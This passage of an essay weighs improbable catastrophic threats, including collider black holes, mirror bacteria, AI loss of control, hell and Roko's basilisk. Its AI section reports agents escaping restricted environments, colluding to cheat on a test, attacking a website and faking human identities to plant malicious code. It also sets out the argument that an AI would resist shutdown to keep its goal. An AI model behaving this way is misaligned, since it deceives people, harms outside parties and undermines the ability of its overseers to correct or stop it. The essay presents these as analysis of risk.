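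Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop American support for the Large Hadron Collider. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and in 2010 an appeals court added that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue. Also in 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint, holding that a general mistrust of the laws of physics was not enough. Both courts required more than a mere possibility of harm, and neither had to resolve the astrophysical questions.

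In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) thinks judges should not trust such safety papers too readily. Before an earlier American collider opened, one team put the chance of disaster at less than 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems, the team lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000. Both figures were upper limits under pessimistic assumptions, so the team did not think disaster was that likely. But the paper contained mistakes, and people had relied on it for reassurance.

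### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for this problem. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety paper's estimate of the chance of catastrophe assumes that its argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possible flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the published estimate.

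Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the LHC, although the chance of an error in the safety assessment might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The table shows how little the published figure matters once it is that small. The numbers in the third column are illustrative.

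| Published estimate | Chance of a serious flaw | Chance of catastrophe if there is one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

Ord and colleagues suppose that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments like the one for the collider is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

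That seems too pessimistic. A mistake in the calculation about white dwarfs would not by itself make the collider dangerous. The machine would still have to produce black holes that survive, lose their charge and grow quickly. If each of these four steps had a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000, well below 0.15%. These are guesses too, and one deep mistake about gravity could affect several of them together. For the same reason, the three stages of the safety argument protect people only to the extent that they can fail separately. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million.

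The formula also limits how confident anyone can be in dismissing hell or the basilisk. A philosopher who gives hell a one in a trillion chance because of a single argument must consider how often such arguments are wrong, which is probably more than 1 time in 1,000. But a flaw in the argument doesn't make the threat likely. Even if there is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument about bluffing is wrong, the basilisk still depends on every other step in Roko's story being true, and the mistake might equally raise the probability of a machine that punishes people who helped. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that it would destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, refusing to drop it seems just as dangerous.

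### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

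In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Some of them had previously hoped to build mirror cells themselves. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages, which explains the danger in several steps:

1. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium.
2. The enzymes that break down ordinary proteins work badly on mirror ones, which would weaken the immune response further.
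3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror ones, and many other predators would struggle to digest them.
4. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, so a mirror bacterium could live on them.

If all this is right, mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with very little to stop them. The group, which included specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and synthetic biology, could check some of the steps without making the organism. For example, experiments had already shown that mirror proteins resist digestion. The last step is more doubtful because nobody knows how well a mirror bacterium would grow in the wild on the limited food it could use.

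The scientists gave no probability of catastrophe. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless new evidence shows it would be safe. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists responded internationally to the warning. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, though its advice does not bind governments. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026.

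Agreement that mirror life should not be created has not made it easy to decide which research to stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" opposes creating it, but finds that preventing it is harder than it sounds. Mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, and some of the tools for making them would also help researchers build a mirror cell.

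The case against creating mirror bacteria is strong even without an estimate of how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living organism, so society would lose little by not creating the bacteria. Nobody has described a comparable catastrophe that creating them would prevent, so the warning also passes Hansson's test of alternative effects.

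### Loss of control over AI

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard argument that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The argument combines the claim that people could build such an AI but not control it with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The danger arises because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible has reason to gather resources and avoid being turned off. It also has reason to keep its goal, because a later version that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips.

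The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligence would surpass people at ethical reasoning too, and would realize that killing everyone for paperclips was wrong. Häggström replies that it could understand every ethical argument and still judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result. He leaves some questions open because there may be objective moral truths that could change the AI's mind.

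AI agents have already shown some of the relevant conduct. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three incidents in which agents got out of restricted software environments and did things nobody had authorized. In one, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, worked together to cheat on a test, and attacked an outside company's website. In another, an agent under test invented human identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the first incident for the evaluation group METR, wrote that it felt more than halfway from earlier cheating to a full AI takeover.

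Cotra was describing how far the behaviour had developed, not estimating a 50% chance of a takeover. The agents' goal in that incident was to pass a test, and nothing in Moody's account suggests that they aimed to rule anyone. But they pursued that narrow goal through deception, cooperation and attacks on other people's computers, much as the argument about intermediate aims predicts. The incidents led more researchers to call for a slowdown, but no small group can settle the matter as Compton and Oppenheimer did, and companies have continued to build more capable systems.

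The best-known forecasting studies predate these incidents. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term predictions) exchanged arguments for months. In 2023, another group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |
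| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years? | 5% |

Months of discussion did little to reconcile the views of the superforecasters and the specialists. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups less on AI progress, but it does not show which is right about extinction. A later analysis found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

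Even the superforecasters' estimate is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Defenders of AI safety work add that it is significant when people who build AI put the chance that their work will kill everyone at 1%, because people who develop malaria vaccines or electric aircraft do not.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of human extinction have neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory, so they have to rely on personal judgment. Nobody can tell which forecasters are good at this, because events this rare provide almost no opportunity to score their forecasts.

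The 2023 survey supports this complaint. When the organizers asked some of the researchers how likely a failure to control AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10%. The median was 5% among others asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way, even though this broader event must be at least as likely. The organizers assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused much of the difference.

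These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement, but weaker reasons to ignore the danger, because some decisions would be the same at any estimate in the range. Suppose a safety measure costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe would. If it removed the danger completely, even the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify it. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, the probability would have to be above 1%, and the superforecasters and the specialists would disagree about whether it was worth the money. Cheap research is therefore much easier to defend than a long and expensive halt, which would need better evidence or more confidence that it would work.

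### The four dangers beside hell and the basilisk

The table applies the five questions from the proposed tests to all six threats. The entries for the atmosphere and the collider describe what people knew, or could have found out, around the time they had to decide.

| Threat | Mechanism | Precursors | Independent support | Open to checking | Cost of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Clear, but too weak | None | Very little | Yes | High |
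| Black holes at the LHC | Needs an unlikely combination | None | Very little | Yes | Moderate |
| Mirror bacteria | Mostly clear | Some | Strong | Partly | Low |
| Loss of control over AI | Plausible but disputed | Some | Considerable but divided | Partly | Low for research, high for a halt |
| Hell | None that anyone can examine | None visible | Some, mostly indirect | Only related claims | High, and may backfire |
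| The basilisk | Fails at the motive | None for punishment | None | Only the reasoning | High, and may backfire |

Teller could explain exactly how a fire in the air would spread, and the calculation showed why it would go out. To be dangerous, a black hole would have had to survive, lose its charge and grow quickly, and no accepted theory predicted this. Biologists understand most of the steps by which mirror bacteria could cause harm, but not how well the bacteria would grow in the wild. The argument about intermediate aims gives a reason why an AI might resist control, but experts dispute whether the AI would succeed. Believers can give God's reasons for punishing people in hell, but they cannot describe a process that anyone else could study. Roko described a process, but he gave the AI no good reason to carry out its threat when a bluff would work as well.

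Nobody had seen even a small patch of air burn through nitrogen fusion. Cosmic rays had caused collisions more violent than the LHC's without any visible damage to the Earth or the stars. Chemists already make mirror proteins, a step towards a mirror cell. AI agents have deceived people and broken out of restricted environments. Living people cannot observe any precursor to hell. Progress in AI brings a superintelligence closer, but no system has shown any tendency to punish people for failing to build one.

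The colleagues who checked Teller's idea soon concluded that he was wrong, and he agreed. Astrophysical evidence about black holes also indicated that the collider was safe, despite its critics' fears. With mirror bacteria, specialists from several fields gave the same warning, including some who had wanted to do the research. Many AI researchers think a catastrophe is a real possibility, but superforecasters who heard the arguments gave it a much lower probability. Millions of people report experiences of God, but many of them learned from each other what to expect, and few of the experiences concern hell. The only support for the basilisk is Roko's argument and later versions of it.

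Physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air, but they measured how readily nitrogen fuses only after the first tests. Astronomers could look for old white dwarfs before the LHC started. Immunologists can study how the body reacts to mirror molecules without making a living mirror cell. Researchers can test whether AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, but a much stronger system might behave differently. Historians can examine a religion's claims about past events, but not its claims about the dead. People can check Roko's reasoning for mistakes, but they cannot examine the hypothetical AI it describes.

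Stopping the atomic bomb would have meant giving up a weapon that its builders thought Germany might get first. Cancelling the LHC would have wasted billions of dollars and much scientific work, but would not have endangered anyone. Giving up mirror bacteria would mean losing a few possible uses, most of them replaceable. Research on controlling AI costs little compared with what companies spend on building it, but a long halt could delay valuable medicines and other benefits. Religious observance can take up much of a person's life, and choosing the wrong religion might make damnation more likely. Roko's AI would demand all of a donor's disposable income, and the money could help to build the machine that the donor fears.

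## What it costs to attend to a threat

Pascal told his readers that they would lose almost nothing by betting on God. They would give up some "poisonous pleasures" and become more honest, humble and generous. Bostrom's mugger wants only a wallet. If the stakes are infinite, even a large sacrifice doesn't change the decision, but it can once a person limits how bad they consider any outcome to be. Under the formula for bounded badness, doubling the sacrifice doubles the credence needed to justify obeying a threat.

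### Belief in hell and happiness

Religious people tend to report being happier than others, at least where religion is common, which seems to support Pascal. In *The Emotional Toll of Hell*, Shariff and Aknin (2014) examined belief in heaven and belief in hell separately.

They first compared 63 countries. Among countries with similar rates of belief in heaven, those where more people believed in hell had lower life satisfaction and worse everyday moods. The two beliefs accounted for 53% of the variation in the countries' life satisfaction rankings. That is a large share, but countries differ in many ways, and the two beliefs are so closely correlated that the result depends on fairly small gaps between them.

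Shariff and Aknin then analyzed survey answers from 257,597 people who rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. After adjusting for income, age, religious attendance and other factors, they found that belief in hell was associated with a score 0.28 points lower, and belief in heaven with one 0.25 points higher. So people who believed in both would be about as satisfied as those who believed in neither, and those who believed only in heaven would be the most satisfied. Being one level higher on a three-level income scale was associated with a larger difference, 0.54 points.

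Unhappy people might find hell easier to believe in, so Shariff and Aknin tested whether thinking about hell affects people's emotions. They asked 417 Americans online to write 100 to 200 words about hell, heaven, or what they had done the day before, and then to rate their emotions from 1 to 5.

| Topic | Happiness | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell | 2.91 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| Heaven | 3.25 | 1.65 | 1.46 |
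| Yesterday | 3.35 | 1.65 | 1.46 |

People who wrote about hell were about 0.4 standard deviations less happy than those who wrote about yesterday, a small to medium effect. Unbelievers felt worse too, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of thinking about hell for a few minutes than about the effect of believing in it for years. Shariff and Aknin measured moods only once, straight after the writing. They also had no group write about something unpleasant but worldly, such as a prison, which might have had the same effect.

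Pérez and Rohde (2022), in *The Relationship Between Religious/Spiritual Beliefs and Subjective Well-Being*, found no clear link between belief in hell and happiness in a 2018 survey of four countries, after adjusting for five other religious beliefs and attendance at services. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that people who believed in hell had lower odds of calling themselves very happy.

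| Country | People surveyed | Believed in hell | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,060 | 72.2% | 0.81 | 0.52 to 1.26 |
| Turkey | 1,353 | 95.3% | 0.37 | 0.11 to 1.26 |
| Denmark | 1,281 | 10.7% | 0.56 | 0.28 to 1.11 |
| Czech Republic | 1,112 | 22.3% | 1.01 | 0.58 to 1.74 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these results is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a substantial effect as well as with none. In Turkey, only 63 people in the sample did not believe in hell and 59 did not believe in heaven, which makes it very hard to separate the two beliefs. The results don't rule out a harmful effect as modest as the one Shariff and Aknin found among individuals.

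Attending services seems to matter more than some of the beliefs. Pérez and Rohde found that Americans who attended regularly had almost twice the odds of reporting very good health as those who never did, though healthy people also find it easier to get to church. An unbeliever who joined a friendly congregation might well end up happier, as Pascal promised. Someone who joined out of fear of hell would also take on a belief in hell, which Shariff and Aknin associate with unhappiness.

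Newer research also suggests that what people believe about God and the afterlife matters for their well-being. Reece (2023) reports in *Eternal outgroups* that some afterlife beliefs predicted more peace of mind and less anxiety about death among Americans. *The effect of thinking about being excluded by God on well-being* (2021) combined three studies and found that people felt better after thinking about being included by God than after thinking about God creating the earth.

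### Fear of improbable things

Psychologists have seldom studied fear of hell directly. According to Christianity Today (2019), earlier researchers often covered it with a single question in a larger study of death anxiety. In *Hell anxiety as non-pathological fear*, Rowatt, Fergus and Leman developed a Hell Anxiety Scale and tested it on 353 undergraduates. Scores were mainly related to how likely the students thought they were to go to hell and whether they believed in free will. Scores were barely related to general fearfulness, so Rowatt and colleagues suggest that hell anxiety may be a rational response to a person's own theology. Hell anxiety was still strongly related to death anxiety. The sample was narrow, and the findings are correlations.

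*Why People Who Believe in God Fear Death* points out that people often fear outcomes they consider improbable. Many people who are afraid of flying, for example, know the accident statistics. The paper suggests that some believers fear hell in this way. A person who gives a threat a one-in-a-million chance may therefore still be troubled by it.

Attending to a threat is much harder on people with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which the obsessions concern sin or morality. In 2002, Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures it with questions about fear of sinning and of punishment by God. A person with scrupulosity may confess or pray over and over to be certain of forgiveness, but the relief soon fades. No observation could settle whether God has forgiven them, so they can go on seeking certainty indefinitely. Telling such a person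 to spend a few months investigating hell could harm them.

### Who benefits from fear of hell

Belief in hell may still be good for other people. Shariff and Aknin cite earlier research in which countries with more believers in hell had lower crime rates and, among developing countries, faster economic growth. In the coin games described earlier, people who believed in punishing gods were also fairer to distant strangers of their own religion. PsyPost's *Believing in hell is linked to fewer casual sexual encounters, study finds* describes similar research on sexual behaviour, based on American surveys from 1972 to 2024. The researchers adjusted for age and income, but a strict upbringing could still explain both the belief and the behaviour.

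In Live Science's *People Who Believe Hell Are Less Happy*, Shariff describes a trade-off between these social benefits and believers' happiness. Even if the benefits are real, they don't support Pascal's argument much, because a person who came to believe in hell would be less happy, while most of the benefit would go to the people they might otherwise have cheated.

Fear of the basilisk has no comparable benefit, because it encourages people to build the machine sooner without giving them any particular reason to be honest with each other.

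### What the basilisk did to its readers

Roko wrote in 2010 that the idea of an AI punishing people had severely worried one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, and given them terrible nightmares. He didn't name the person, who wished to remain anonymous. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

Nobody knows how many other readers the basilisk distressed. RationalWiki's article says that some people were seriously distressed by such ideas even when they were fairly sure the problem was silly. LessWrong's entry quotes a longtime user, Gwern, as saying that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. The entry adds that outsiders who claimed otherwise had cited no evidence except the moderators' behaviour, but it concedes that the ban made information hard to collect. Both accounts could be right,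 since a few people could have been badly frightened while a large majority were unconcerned.

The best-documented believer in something like the basilisk is Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group known as the Zizians, which news reports link to six deaths. In the *New York Times* article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.*, Beam (2025) reports that LaSota could not stop thinking about the basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's threat was nearly the reverse, since it was aimed at people who did too little to save it. At least one person, then, has really feared something like the machine philosophers imagined that punishes the opposite behavior.

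When Beam wrote, prosecutors had not charged LaSota with carrying out any of the killings, though they suggested that she was the force behind the violence. Her lawyer in a Pennsylvania case said she was innocent of the charges there. *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) reports that prosecutors have since charged another member, Michelle Zajko, with murdering her parents. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that LaSota was going to represent herself in a federal gun case in November 2026.

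None of this shows that the basilisk caused a death. Beam writes that the killings seemed to stem less from ideology than from a mix of revenge and mental health problems. The Nation (2025) identifies the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, rather than the basilisk, as a constant element in the group's ideology, and many people have that fear without hurting anyone.

### The ban on LessWrong

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic for about five years. He later explained that he was shocked that Roko had published an idea Roko believed could cause future AIs to torture anyone who thought about it. Yudkowsky didn't think Roko was right, but he feared that some unknown variant might work.

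An idea that can harm people who learn of it is an example of an information hazard. Yudkowsky thought that reading about the basilisk had no benefit for anyone, so its probability of being true was irrelevant. Let *b* be the benefit of reading about it, *s* the distress it causes, *p* the probability that some version of the threat works, and *D* the harm if it does. Publishing is worthwhile only if

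*b* > *s* + *p* × *D*.

If *b* is zero, publishing is a mistake however small *p* is, so Yudkowsky's reasoning holds, but *p* matters once *b* is even slightly above zero. If *D* is enormous, the rule starts to look like Pascal's mugging, because anyone could demand silence about an idea by claiming that some version of it might lead to torture.

*b* was probably not zero. Roko was objecting to a proposed goal for AI, and if he was right, the people designing it needed to know. But he could have told them privately, which would have had most of the benefit with far fewer readers.

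Yudkowsky also had to consider how people would react to a ban. According to LessWrong's entry, the ban had the opposite of its intended effect because other websites took up the forbidden topic. To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 people would have read the post if he had ignored it, the ban raised that to a million, and the idea distressed one reader in a thousand. The ban would then have increased the number of distressed readers from one to a thousand. The basilisk did get more attention than most deleted forum posts, and by 2014 *Slate* was calling it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The ban also kept LessWrong members from explaining on the site why they rejected the argument, so for several years most people learned about it from RationalWiki, whose editors had trouble following it.

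Yudkowsky has said he would have kept quiet if he had known what would happen. But one failure doesn't show that suppressing an idea always backfires. When a moderator deletes something and nobody notices, nobody writes about it, so the cases people know about are mostly failures.

### The cost of being easy to threaten

Giving in to threats also encourages others to make them. To illustrate one way of discouraging threats, Yudkowsky describes a game in which two players can share $10 if they agree how to divide it. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns the other player slightly less than $5 on average.

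This policy costs him something. Always agreeing would get him $4 from that player, while his policy gets him about $3.33. But if he always agreed, everyone who found out could demand $6, and he would get $4 every time. If his policy persuades most players to accept an even split, and a fraction *f* of them demand $6 anyway, he gets an average of about

5 × (1 − *f*) + 3.33 × *f*.

This is more than $4 as long as *f* is below about 60%.

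Someone who would fund AI development for fear of the basilisk can also be exploited, even if no superintelligence exists, because any fundraiser could describe a worse machine and ask for more money. A person who joins a church because its hell is the most frightening can be exploited in the same way, though joining after weighing the evidence for its teachings is different.

### What the costs rule out

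Reading about either threat for ten minutes is a very small burden for most people. But spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 invented threats would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks, so nobody should feel obliged to hear every new version. People prone to obsessive fears have good reason to avoid reading about even one.

Investigating a threat for months is a greater burden. It may still be worthwhile for hell, since there is far more evidence to examine than for the basilisk, but only for someone who can study the question without becoming frightened.

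Obeying a threat needs the most justification, because it could take all of a donor's spare income or much of a convert's life. The worry that AI could destroy humanity is better supported, but the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan told Beam that people should still save for retirement and have children if they want them. Brennan thinks people who live as if the world will end in five years will go insane, even if it is.
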